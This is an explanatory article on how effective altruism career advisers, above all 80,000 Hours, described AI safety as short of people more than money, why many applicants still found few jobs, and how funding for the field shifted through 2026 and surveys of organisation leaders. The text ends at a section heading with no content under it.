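# Talent-gap messaging in effective altruism and the surplus of applicants for AI safety jobs

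## Who said that AI safety lacked people more than money, and to whom?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Many of them came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that too few people were working to prevent one, which is known as AI safety work. From about 2015 to 2019, career advisers in the movement, above all the organisation 80,000 Hours, told readers that AI safety and some related fields lacked people more than money. Many readers acted on this advice but found that employers rejected nearly all applicants. Some described the experience in widely read posts, and the advisers later said that parts of their message had misled readers.

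The message reversed the movement's best-known early career advice, which was to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. That advice came naturally to people who had started by asking how to spend money well and who looked to GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. The alternative is direct work, which means working on a problem oneself instead of funding others who do. In *The career and the community* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo recalled that readers first heard that the movement was mainly short of funds, and then that direct work was the most valuable path and was short of talent.

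80,000 Hours publishes career guides and a podcast, runs a job board, and advises some people one-on-one. In *The career and the community*, Ngo wrote that talk of a talent shortage had particularly misled recent graduates who had not yet built up skills on the job.

### EA jobs and AI safety jobs

People in the later dispute often conflate jobs at EA organisations with jobs in AI safety. An AI safety job is a paid post at any employer, in research, engineering, policy or operations, whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. An EA organisation is one founded or mainly run by people who identify with effective altruism. A GiveWell researcher who compares health charities works at an EA organisation, but the job has nothing to do with AI. A safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has an AI safety job outside any EA organisation. An office manager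 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has an AI safety job at an EA organisation.

80,000 Hours itself made a similar distinction in *Working at effective altruist organisations*, a career profile from June 2017 with some later updates. The profile covered nonprofits whose leaders identify with effective altruism, and left technical research at MIRI and academic research at two university institutes to other profiles. Nobody can estimate the odds of getting a job at DeepMind from the number of applicants GiveWell rejected.

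### Money and posts around 2015

AI safety was a very small field in 2015. Besides MIRI, the main employers were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, by its co-founder Benjamin Todd, described the field's finances that November. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, had added $1 million. It had more money to give, but according to Todd, it judged that $1 million would cover the good proposals still without funding.

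Jobs were scarce too. In Wiblin's *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Brundage, a researcher at FHI, recalled that about three years earlier people had worried whether there would be any jobs in AI safety. He thought the worry had deterred some graduate students. A funder who said there was money to spare and a graduate who said there was nowhere to apply could both be right, because money had arrived faster than anyone had built institutions to spend it on salaries.

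### From GiveWell's surplus to "talent gaps"

The idea that the movement had more money than people first came up in connection with GiveWell rather than AI. According to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013), GiveWell had moved over $9.5 million to its top charities in 2012, and the sum was roughly doubling each year. It had also just formed a partnership with Good Ventures, a new foundation with billions of dollars. In a conference call on careers that year, which Todd later quoted at length, Karnofsky called GiveWell "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". He thought much of the bottleneck was finding people who knew how to get things done, though he allowed that this might be temporary. He wanted members to go into many different fields and become really good at things the movement could not yet do, which is different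 from asking them to apply to GiveWell.

A year later he made a point that got much less attention. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he said that his team's top causes seemed to have too few people working on them because there was too little money, "so it's going to be hard getting a job in them". He thought jobs would probably be easier to find in climate and energy, which already had money, and that shortages of money and talent tended to go together. On this view, a cause can need many more workers and still have no vacancies, and job-seekers need quite different advice from donors.

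Todd's article of November 2015 developed earlier, scattered remarks into a general argument. He claimed that most of the causes the movement supported, including AI safety, needed suitable people more than extra donations, so more members should move from earning to give into direct work. He called a cause talent-constrained when one more suitable paid worker would add much more than a donation equal to that worker's salary. He was partly responding to a post on the movement's online forum whose author wanted 50% to 80% of members to earn to give in the long run. The post based this on the example of a charity that hands out malaria nets, which a couple of people can run and which can use millions of dollars. Todd replied that anyone who started from FHI or GiveWell, neither of which needed much extra money, would reach the opposite conclusion.

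Todd asked readers to do less earning to give, to explore neglected fields, and to acquire the skills that EA organisations and the leading causes lacked. His list for global catastrophic risks included AI risk researchers, and managers and operations staff for AI safety institutes. He gave only indirect evidence about the chances of being hired. He wrote that FHI and CSER had raised large academic grants and "may not be able to fill all their positions with talented researchers", and that other funders, some of them billionaires, would have liked to pay for safety research but did not think there were enough capable people. He also cautioned that the skills took many years to gain and that only a fraction of people had the right skills to fill any one gap. He gave no figures for how many people applied for such posts.

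### 2017: the call for strategists

80,000 Hours published three pieces in June 2017 that touched on AI safety careers. In one of them, a profile of EA organisations, it wrote that large donors would usually pay for anybody who could contribute significantly, so that "anyone above the bar gets hired and is not replaceable". A candidate is replaceable, in this sense, if the next person in line would have done the job about as well. 80,000 Hours added that organisations had been trying to fill some roles for a while without success, and that, as a rule of thumb, a person who might fit one of these roles probably had few better ways to do good.

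80,000 Hours outlined the requirements. Web developers and managers needed at least two years of experience, and researchers needed a record of useful contributions to research in the community. Organisations were unlikely to hire people from outside the movement, so 80,000 Hours advised readers to attend its conferences, volunteer, or carry out a project to show their ability. For technical AI safety research, people had to be able to get into and finish a top-20 doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics. The profile gave no acceptance rates. Since the promise covered only people who met the requirements, its value to any reader depended on how many others also met them.

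The other two pieces dealt with AI policy and strategy, the study of how governments, companies and others should handle advanced AI. The mismatch between headline and content is clearest in the interview by Robert Wiblin, then the director of research at 80,000 Hours. Its title referred to the world's "desperate need" for strategists and policy experts. Wiblin asked whether jobs at places like DeepMind and OpenAI were extremely competitive, and Brundage answered that they were "pretty competitive", as was anything related to AI. Wiblin then said he had met really smart people who wanted to enter the field, but there were not "that many groups that are hiring". Brundage advised searching widely, working in adjacent areas if necessary, and expecting more openings as teams grew. When Wiblin asked which vacancy he most wished somebody would fill, Brundage named a policy researcher post at DeepMind.

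In the companion piece, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, published on 7 June, Brundage (2017) urged readers to "dive in headfirst" by learning, meeting people in the field, gaining experience in government or industry, and trying to solve the problems. In the updated text, his "nearly comprehensive list" of places doing research on long-term AI policy has eight entries, including DeepMind, OpenAI, and a handful of university centres and think tanks. He wrote that at least one of them usually had a job open, and that a newcomer might rise very quickly because the pool of talent was small. He recommended applying for key roles as soon as they opened, "so long as you have a back-up plan". 80,000 Hours also offered readers personal coaching, through which they might hear about vacancies that employers had not yet advertised.

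In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year, posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He told anyone who wished to work in the field that "you are wanted in this space", but warned that a large majority, "even extremely talented people, will not be able to directly contribute immediately". The field first needed what he called disentanglement research, which means breaking a huge, ill-defined question, such as how to avoid an arms race in AI, into questions that ordinary researchers can study. Few people could do it, and he knew of no good way to identify them except by their past success.

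Flynn asked the few who might have this skill, or certain kinds of scarce expertise, to get in touch. He advised everyone else to study, build careers in positions of influence, preferably in government, and wait for the bottleneck to clear. FHI also had four operations posts to fill within months. One reader commented that the post had made the problem vivid but had discouraged them from helping with it. Another commenter, evidently on the staff of 80,000 Hours, replied that anyone in the movement who wanted to work on AI policy or strategy, including in support roles, "should absolutely get in touch" about coaching. 80,000 Hours had a website, a podcast and a much larger readership than Flynn, who had written as an individual on a forum.

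### 2018: operations and "priority paths"

In March 2018, Todd and Duda argued in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* that jobs running budgets, offices, events and recruitment were among the highest-impact roles in the movement "right now". They relied largely on interviews with people who had done such work and on a survey of organisation leaders published by 80,000 Hours, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017).

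80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, at least in the revised text now published, did more than any of the other pieces to raise readers' estimate of their own chances. It said that people often thought they would be a poor fit "when actually they seem to us like promising candidates". It described a background in operations as useful but not necessary, since someone smart and hardworking with the right mindset could usually learn the job fairly quickly. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told readers who recognised the skill in themselves that "you are special", and that FHI, MIRI and other places needed their help. 80,000 Hours asked such readers to get in touch and offered to help match them with positions. The article also said that excellent staff differed greatly from merely good ones, and that most roles called for a commitment to effective altruism. But most people who read such an article already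 had that commitment, and would have taken that requirement as encouragement.

The message continued to circulate through the summer. In June the advisers recorded an episode with Tara Mac Aulay, who had risen from head of operations to chief executive at the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours' *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* advertised a discussion of what the advisers had got wrong in the article. In July 80,000 Hours went over the article's arguments again with Tanya Singh, who did operations work at FHI.

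On 12 August 2018, 80,000 Hours published *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*, an attempt to put its advice in one place. The advisers summarised it for the movement's forum in *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research*. They described five broad categories of career, which "should produce at least one good option for almost all graduates", and ten "priority paths" that could enable the right person to do an especially large amount of good. Readers were to draw up a shortlist from these. Anyone reading quickly could have thought that the priority paths, too, were meant for almost all graduates. The pseudonymous blogger agent18, in *Is EA bottlenecked*, quoted a passage in which the advisers gave prominence to research, policy and nonprofit jobs and a lower priority to earning to give.

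Most readers had only the articles to rely on. According to the *October 2018 EA Newsletter* (2018), 80,000 Hours planned to recruit and advise a hundred or more people in person in the last months of 2018, a small number compared with the readership it was inviting to get in touch. agent18, who had followed the site since 2017 and read nearly everything on it, applied for coaching and did not get it. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 later reviewed the articles to work out which workers were in short supply. Each article named particular kinds: researchers, strategists, managers, operations staff. agent18 asked, "then who else is left?", since together the articles covered everything in AI except earning to give.

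## What did "talent-constrained" mean, and did the argument for it hold?

In his November 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd defined the term more narrowly than most people later used it. He said a cause lacks talent of type X if one more paid worker with X "would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary". The definition applies to one type of worker at a time, so a cause can badly need machine learning researchers while having all the office managers it can use. It compares the value of another worker with that of more funding, regardless of how many people want the job.

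Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something its marginal product. Write MP_L for the progress that one more suitable worker would add in a year, MP_M for the progress from one more dollar, and w for the salary. The cause is talent-constrained if

MP_L ≫ w × MP_M

where ≫ means "is much greater than". If the right-hand side is the larger one, the cause needs the donation more than the worker. Todd also offered economists a version in elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The two versions agree as long as the money in question is the wage bill for that type of worker, because 1% more workers then cost 1% more money.

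Suppose an institute employs five researchers at $80,000 each and measures its progress in finished studies. It has $2 million in the bank and no plans for it. A sixth good researcher would finish two studies a year, whereas an $80,000 donation would pay for travel and a part-time assistant and yield perhaps a quarter of a study. The institute is talent-constrained because the researcher would add eight times as much research as the donation.

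Now suppose that the same institute has spent its reserve and its five researchers are queuing for computer time. An $80,000 donation for more computing would let them finish three more studies a year. A sixth researcher would join the queue and add only half a study. The donation would add six times as many studies as the new researcher, even though the researchers' talent hasn't changed.

An ordinary employer would not stay in the first position for long. If a researcher adds eight times as much as anything else the institute could buy for $80,000, it should keep hiring until the advantage disappears. Anyone who claims a talent gap will last therefore has to explain what stops employers from hiring more people. Todd accepted that money always buys talent at some rate. He thought the rate was poor and hiring was slow in a talent-constrained cause, because employers had to offer unusually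 high salaries or wait for people to train.

### Why Todd expected the shortage to last

Todd first argued that funding was about to grow quickly. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, since many of them had high earning potential but had only just started work. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion, but was granting only several tens of millions of dollars a year. At a 5% return, $8 billion earns $400 million a year, so the fund would shrink only if it gave away more than that each year. Karnofsky had written that he expected the amounts "to rise sharply in the next year or two". Todd knew of nothing that would expand the supply of direct workers at a similar speed.

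Money is also fungible, so any donor can fill a funding gap once somebody has identified it. But only a few people can fill a gap for, say, a research manager, and the employer has to find them, check their skills and come to trust them. Todd thought this took a long time and that the movement should start at once. He added, more tentatively, that large donors could take the best funding opportunities before small donors got to them, which left small donors with less to gain from looking.

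In a footnote that he called especially uncertain, Todd gave a further reason, the principal-agent problem. An employer cannot easily make staff pursue the employer's aims when their own aims differ and their work is hard to check. He imagined paying ordinary computer scientists, who did not care about existential risk, to research the dangers of AI. The questions would be vague, the funder could hardly tell from day to day whether the work was going well, and the scientists would struggle to guess which lines of research the funder thought most important. A funder who had run out of people with the same values would have to give up on such work or pay "much, much more". Todd thought money was still the main limit for malaria nets and cash transfers because they are easy to monitor.

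The argument depends heavily on the footnote's requirement of shared values. Without it, the new donors could have hired from the whole labour market, which has millions of technically able people. With it, they could hire only from the movement and people close to it, a few thousand at most in 2015. The requirement probably also affected how readers understood the article. Someone who read 80,000 Hours, shared its values and had a good degree could easily conclude that they were the kind of person who was scarce, when shared values were only one of the requirements.

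Todd raised several objections himself. Each talent gap suits only a fraction of people, whereas anybody can give to a funding gap. The effect of adding a worker is harder to measure than that of adding money to a proven programme. And a person who is "30% altruistic" can donate 30% of their income but can rarely devote 30% of their working time to a cause. He agreed that these were reasons for the movement to start with money, but thought it should now move on.

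### The evidence on AI safety

Todd's case for AI safety took up one paragraph of the article. He pointed to the recent grants, the university posts that might stay empty and the wealthy funders waiting for capable people. He added that "even raising salaries won't help significantly", because the skills took many years to gain and few people were interested in the research. Some funders worried instead that nobody could make progress on the problem at all. He wrote that the priority for them was for someone to demonstrate progress, and that earlier demonstrations had brought in much more money.

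These facts fit the definition, but they do not all point to the same shortage. Open Philanthropy had stopped at $1 million because it had too few good proposals. Research proposals come from people who can design and lead projects, so this suggests a shortage of research leaders. Graduates who hope to join somebody else's project do not relieve that shortage, and it leaves them with fewer projects to join. Some funders doubted that progress was possible, and a researcher whose proposal they turned down would have said that the field was short of money. Unfilled posts at Oxford and Cambridge would have been the best evidence of a staff shortage, but Todd wrote only that the institutes might not fill their posts.

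The claim about salaries is convincing for the short run. No salary could have produced an experienced AI safety researcher within a few months in 2015, when hardly any existed. The claim is much weaker over five years, because good pay can draw machine learning researchers out of industry and affect what students specialise in. The field's largest funder now acts as if pay matters. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, its head of AI safety grants wrote that it was encouraging the organisations it funds to consider larger budgets, including for higher salaries, so they could compete for the best people.

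### Could employers simply have paid more?

Some twenty months before Todd's article, Vipul Naik had asked in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014) why employers who said they would give up large sums for a brilliant recruit did not offer those sums to recruits. He considered five possible answers. Employers might not have the cash, but then their problem was money. The right people might be extremely rare, but then employers should advertise high salaries, because people consider an organisation's usual pay when deciding whether to apply. Employers might believe that truly committed people should accept low pay, which Naik thought made some sense for EA organisations. Large differences in pay might cause resentment among staff. Or donors might dislike high salaries, so that a charity that paid its chief executive $300,000 would lose support.

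A stronger version of the point about differences in pay does not depend on resentment. When an employer pays one researcher more, similar researchers learn what it is willing to pay and can ask for the same. Suppose an institute has ten researchers on $80,000 and an eleventh will come only for $120,000. If the other ten get the same rise, the new recruit costs $120,000 plus ten times $40,000, or $520,000 a year. An institute that valued the recruit at $400,000 a year would sensibly leave the post empty, even though its director could truthfully say that the right person would be worth five times the normal salary.

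This reply shows that a talent gap can persist even when everyone acts rationally. It also implies that the gap is partly about money, since an institute with a large enough surplus would mind the $520,000 less and might raise everyone's pay. Todd concedes something similar with his phrase about paying "much, much more". So Naik's objection undermines the idea that extra money would have been of little use, but it does not refute the claim that AI safety was talent-constrained.

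Naik's objection and the reply both concern candidates who stay away because the pay is too low. Low pay might explain why a leading machine learning researcher stayed at Google, but it cannot explain why employers later rejected people who had seen the salary and applied anyway.

### Different causes, different shortages

Todd's article discussed causes one by one, but the phrase that caught on was about effective altruism as a whole. The forum post *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (2018) objected to this. It estimated that work on global poverty was short of about 10 people from the movement and about $86 million. Supplying that money would take 1,720 people earning to give, each donating half of a $100,000 salary. The post put the gap in AI at about 50 people, with little need for money because projects were turning even large funders away. It estimated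 that animal advocacy needed more than 100 people. Whether animal advocacy also needed money depended on whether one agreed with Lewis Bollard, who controlled nearly half of the field's funding through Open Philanthropy's grants and a smaller fund.

These were rough guesses, and she was least sure of the figure for AI. But 50 is a very small number given the general advice to consider direct work. Even if the true figure was five times higher, only 250 people were needed in a field that 80,000 Hours was recommending to readers around the world. One commenter observed that 50 would be a large gap for a field that might have had only about 50 workers. That is true, and it helps explain the misunderstanding, because a shortage can be severe for employers and still amount to very few jobs. Another commenter pointed out that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which did some work on AI, was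 short of money, so even within AI the balance between shortages of people and money differed between employers.

Todd agreed that each cause had different needs, and said it was often clearer to name the type of talent. For example, AI safety was very short of people with deep machine learning expertise, while global poverty was not. But he said when 80,000 Hours called the landscape more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, it typically meant that members of the movement could generally do more good through direct work than by earning to give.

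This test differs from the one in 2015. Take a trader who could donate $400,000 a year or accept a research job that pays $80,000. The 2015 definition compares her research with a donation of $80,000, while the 2018 version compares it with the $400,000 she could donate. If her research would do as much good as a $200,000 donation, the cause passes the first test, but she should keep trading. For somebody who could donate only $5,000, the second test is much easier to pass than the first. So "talent-constrained" could be a description of a field or advice to a particular person, and the two could conflict.

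Animal advocacy also shows how quickly the balance can change. In 2015 Todd had named factory farming as the main exception to his rule, because the head of a charity evaluator had told him that vegan groups had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers and no money to hire them. By September 2017 Bollard was saying on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the field was now shorter of talent than of money, chiefly because Open Philanthropy had entered it about eighteen months earlier. A commenter on the forum doubted this, and thought that the animal charities' talent gap was largely a funding gap, since most of them paid poorly even by the standards of nonprofits. Naik had made the same objection, and it seems rather plausible for animal charities.

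### A valuable hire is not a likely hire

Todd's 2015 article gave readers a reason not to infer good job prospects from a talent gap. He wrote that many scientists cannot get academic posts because there is too little money to pay them. Yet he classed science as more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, because many of the best researchers do get posts and they achieve far more than the median researcher. When 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors how much money they would give up each year to get an "especially good researcher", the lowest answer was around £100,000, and two gave figures in the millions. Those answers do not imply that a new biology graduate can easily find an academic post.

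Suppose the invented institute with $2 million in the bank advertises for a researcher, 200 people apply, and three of them can do the work. It hires all three and would take a fourth. It is still talent-constrained in Todd's sense, even though it has rejected 98.5% of its applicants. Suppose instead that 60 of the 200 can do the work but the institute can train only three newcomers a year. One more good applicant then adds almost nothing, because the institute lacks people to do the training. A rejected applicant would find it hard to tell the two situations apart. The sensible response differs, though, because most applicants in the first case need different skills, while in the second more skill may not help.

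Todd himself discussed both the value of a hire and the odds of being hired in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). He wrote that he would typically prefer one more person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant or operations specialist, to one more donor giving between $400,000 and $4 million a year. He also counted about 40 vacancies for such roles posted on the 80,000 Hours job board over two months across all its top recommended problem areas, which suggests 240 a year. He estimated that perhaps 1,000 members of the movement were early in their careers and wanted this kind of job. That makes about four seekers for every vacancy, not counting applicants from outside the movement. He told readers that there was "a reasonable chance it doesn't work out".

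For leadership roles, Todd valued the right person at upwards of $3 million a year in donations, and often over $10 million. He concluded that even a 10% chance of success made the attempt worth $300,000 to $2 million a year in expectation. This is reasonable advice to a movement if the estimates are anywhere near right, because one success in ten attempts can justify the effort of all ten. But the nine people who fail bear most of the loss. Todd did tell everyone to have a backup plan, and he recommended building skills useful elsewhere. By then, 80,000 Hours had preferred for some years to name specific skill shortages, following its 2018 article on misconceptions about talent gaps.

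### Did people become scarcer than money?

In late 2015, Todd forecast that the balance would shift further towards a shortage of people over the next two to five years. When he returned to the question in July 2021, he warned that his figures were extremely rough, mostly off the top of his head, and that the total for committed funds could easily be wrong by $10 billion. By then a large share of the money belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he intended to donate most of his wealth.

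| | 2015 | 2020 or 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds committed to the movement's causes | about $10 billion | about $46 billion | 4.6 times |
| The same without the FTX fortune | about $10 billion | about $30 billion | 3 times |
| Money spent per year | about $160 million | about $420 million | 2.6 times |
| Active members | about 2,500 | about 7,400 | 3 times |

The table uses estimates from 80,000 Hours, except that the second row subtracts the $16.5 billion Todd attributed to FTX. The 2015 membership figure is the least reliable, because it comes from an illustration whose figures Todd called "semi-made-up". In the first row, funds grew considerably faster than people, so the forecast appears to have come true, if slightly late. Without FTX, the two grew at about the same rate. The money donors actually spent, which pays salaries, grew no faster than the membership.

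Todd wrote that in 2017 to 2019, even while 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, was publishing its calls for strategists and operations staff, he had thought the number of people might be catching up with the available money, because no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Most of the later growth in funds came from the boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies in 2020 and 2021. In a 2020 podcast for 80,000 Hours, he said that the movement had passed through a stage of needing money and then one of needing talent, and that it now mainly lacked specialist skills and the capacity to manage and train people.

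Open Philanthropy's grants grew much as Todd had expected, from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then held them steady for several years while it assessed its progress and built up its staff. The predicted boom in earning to give is harder to check. The closest available figures are for annual donations through GiveWell from everyone except Open Philanthropy, a different group from people earning to give. Those donations doubled from about $40 million in 2015 to $80 million in 2019, far short of a tenfold rise.

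To show the size of the surplus, Todd imagined that donors had $50 billion and could spend 2% of it, or $1 billion, every year without running it down. If they employed 30% of 7,500 members, or 2,250 people, at $100,000 each, the salaries would come to $225 million a year, leaving $775 million. By comparison, Todd estimated from survey data that about 650 people worked at EA organisations in 2019. The comparison is crude, since donors also employ people elsewhere, but it supports both the advisers, who said there was money for many more salaries, and the applicants, who found that the jobs did not exist.

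### The collapse of FTX and the return of funding gaps

Todd had warned in 2021 that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80%, but he still expected the surplus of money to last for at least another five years. FTX collapsed sixteen months later, in November 2022, and so did the FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become a major funder of work on AI and other long-term risks. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in those fields. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited people affected by the Future Fund's collapse to apply, but said it would judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to rise.

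Nearly three months after announcing the pause, Holden Karnofsky (2023) described the new standard in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. His team had ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these fields over the previous eighteen months, together with some made by the FTX funders, and worked out how far down the list it could afford to go. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past grantmaking, by dollar value, would clearly have met the new standard, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions. His best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

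Besides the loss of FTX, Karnofsky cited a fall in Meta's share price, which mattered because much of Open Philanthropy's money comes from a co-founder of Facebook. He also cited growth in the number of people and projects looking for grants. He expected Open Philanthropy's spending in these fields to stay level or rise, because there were now "so many more good otherwise-unfunded giving opportunities". That comes close to describing a funding-constrained field. Seven years of urging people towards direct work had presumably contributed to the growth in projects, but the money to fund them had turned out to depend on a couple of fortunes.

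By the end of 2024, Todd was recommending AI safety to donors. He wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024) that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT and that funding did not seem to have kept pace. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. MIRI, one of the main employers in 2015, was among the groups affected. This weakens one premise of his original argument, that money is fungible, because money is fungible only if somebody is willing to move it. When one donor supplies most of a field's funds, an organisation that donor won't support can be desperately short of cash even while the field as a whole looks rich.

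The largest funder drew the same conclusion. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* described total spending in the field as still too low. It said that Coefficient Giving could typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas. A funder looking for partners has an interest in saying so, but the claim would be odd if extra money had little use in the field.

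### 2025 and 2026

Funding has grown quickly since then. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

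Other funders have also expanded, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory kept by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice, two funders have no figure for 2025, and several of the 2026 figures are plans. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, goes from nothing in 2025 to an expected $250 million in 2026, but by November it had not published a list of its grants for AI safety and related work.

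Talent-gap language has returned with this money. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that there were "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that its own main limit was staff time. Its programme director Luke Muehlhauser had made a similar appeal that spring in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of it was held up because only a tiny number of people could find and check good projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it planned to, and it had just extended a deadline because too few had applied.

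This is a talent gap by Todd's 2015 definition, and an extreme one, since a fund that cannot spend what it has would gain nothing from a salary's worth of extra donations. But the shortage is in one occupation. A commenter who had been a temporary grantmaker for another fund replied that he could immediately name five AI safety organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser answered that such groups might want money from other sources, might have plans that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, or might be waiting in its queue. Any that are in the queue are short of money for now because Coefficient Giving has too few staff.

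The shortage did not always produce vacancies either. In its September post, Coefficient Giving said that it was "hiring aggressively". According to Manifund, its careers page listed no open roles by 15 October, though people could still register their interest. Of the five largest funders in the directory, only the OpenAI Foundation was advertising jobs that autumn. Grantmakers employ few people, so this is weak evidence about research posts, but it does show that even an employer that is sincerely short of staff may have no jobs to apply for in a given month.

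Much more money may be coming. The AI company Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). That is more than twice all the funds Todd counted in 2021. Many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), but nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety rather than global health, animal welfare or other causes.

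Coefficient Giving is already preparing for the expected influx of money. It argued that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. Todd made a similar prediction in 2015, when he expected new donors to outpace the supply of people. The forecast again depends on a few fortunes held mostly in shares. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. In 2021 Todd warned that if the founders of FTX tried to sell a large part of their stakes, the price would probably crash.

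## What did the surveys of organisation leaders measure?

80,000 Hours based its talk of talent gaps partly on surveys of leaders of EA organisations. In 2017 and 2018, these leaders said on average that a lack of talent held them back more than a lack of money. They also put a dollar value on their recent hires, typically hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior employee and a million or more for a senior one. Readers could easily conclude from these figures that EA organisations were desperate for staff.

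### Who answered

80,000 Hours ran the 2017 survey mostly at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California, that August. The 38 respondents included a few independent researchers and large donors, and the rest came from 17 named organisations. 80,000 Hours put the response rate at 86%. It repeated most of the questions in June 2018 and published the answers in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). About two-thirds of the people it asked responded, 37 in all.

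The advisers wanted to survey at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with the movement. That is a reasonable way to survey EA organisations, but it provides limited information about AI safety employers. Only eight of the 37 people surveyed in 2018 worked at research groups with AI safety staff. MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind had one respondent each, Open Philanthropy had four, and 80,000 Hours itself had three.

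Jacy Reese, who had taken the 2017 survey, objected to its balance in a comment on 80,000 Hours' forum post announcing the results. By Reese's count, about 14 respondents worked for organisations that build or advise the movement, 12.5 for ones concerned with the far future, 3 for ones working on global poverty and 1.5 for ones working on animal welfare. 80,000 Hours replied that it had tried to cover every organisation that met its definition and had listed them all near the top of the article. Reese was mainly worried about the results on priorities between causes, but the imbalance also affects the hiring figures, because the few poverty and animal groups that 80,000 Hours later asked gave much lower figures.

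### Feeling short of talent

On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated how much talent and funding each constrained their organisation. The 2017 and 2018 reports give slightly different averages for 2017, so the table shows both, with the 2017 report's figure first. The ranges leave out the lowest and highest tenth of answers.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent constraint, average | 2.5 or 2.6 | 2.8 |
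| Funding constraint, average | 1.2 or 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Value of a recent junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Range for a junior hire | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Value of a recent senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Range for a senior hire | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

The ratings show that leaders felt short of people, but it is harder to tell which kind of people they lacked. A director might choose 3 for talent because they could not find a single good researcher, or because they had found several but had nobody to supervise them.

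The Centre for Effective Altruism, which organised the Leaders Forum, tried to separate these cases in a later survey. It sent a questionnaire to 56 invitees in the summer of 2019 and got 33 replies. Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, reported that the scale now ran from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that an organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. On that definition, the director with good candidates and no supervisors should answer 1. The ratings hardly changed from 2018, which is some evidence that leaders really thought outstanding candidates were scarce.

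When Gertler's respondents could name other constraints, they mentioned the capacity to manage and train new staff far more often than anything else. One wrote that learning and teaching new kinds of work held the organisation back "much more than the availability of good candidates". Another said they could have hired more researchers if they had better supervision to offer. 80,000 Hours had noticed something similar in 2018, when many organisations reported that neither money nor talent constrained them heavily. 80,000 Hours suggested that these organisations might already be the right size, or might lack ideas or managers.

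In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked 18 leaders how much more good their organisations would do over the next three years if their funding doubled, and how much more if their pool of applicants doubled, allowing for quality. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for applicants. With larger organisations weighted more heavily, the averages were 28% and 49%. Leaders therefore valued doubling applicants more than doubling funding, but by less than two to one, and they thought extra money would be quite useful. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people might have understood a doubled applicant pool in very different ways. Twice as many people as good as the best current applicant would be worth much more than twice as many ordinary applications.

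### Which skills?

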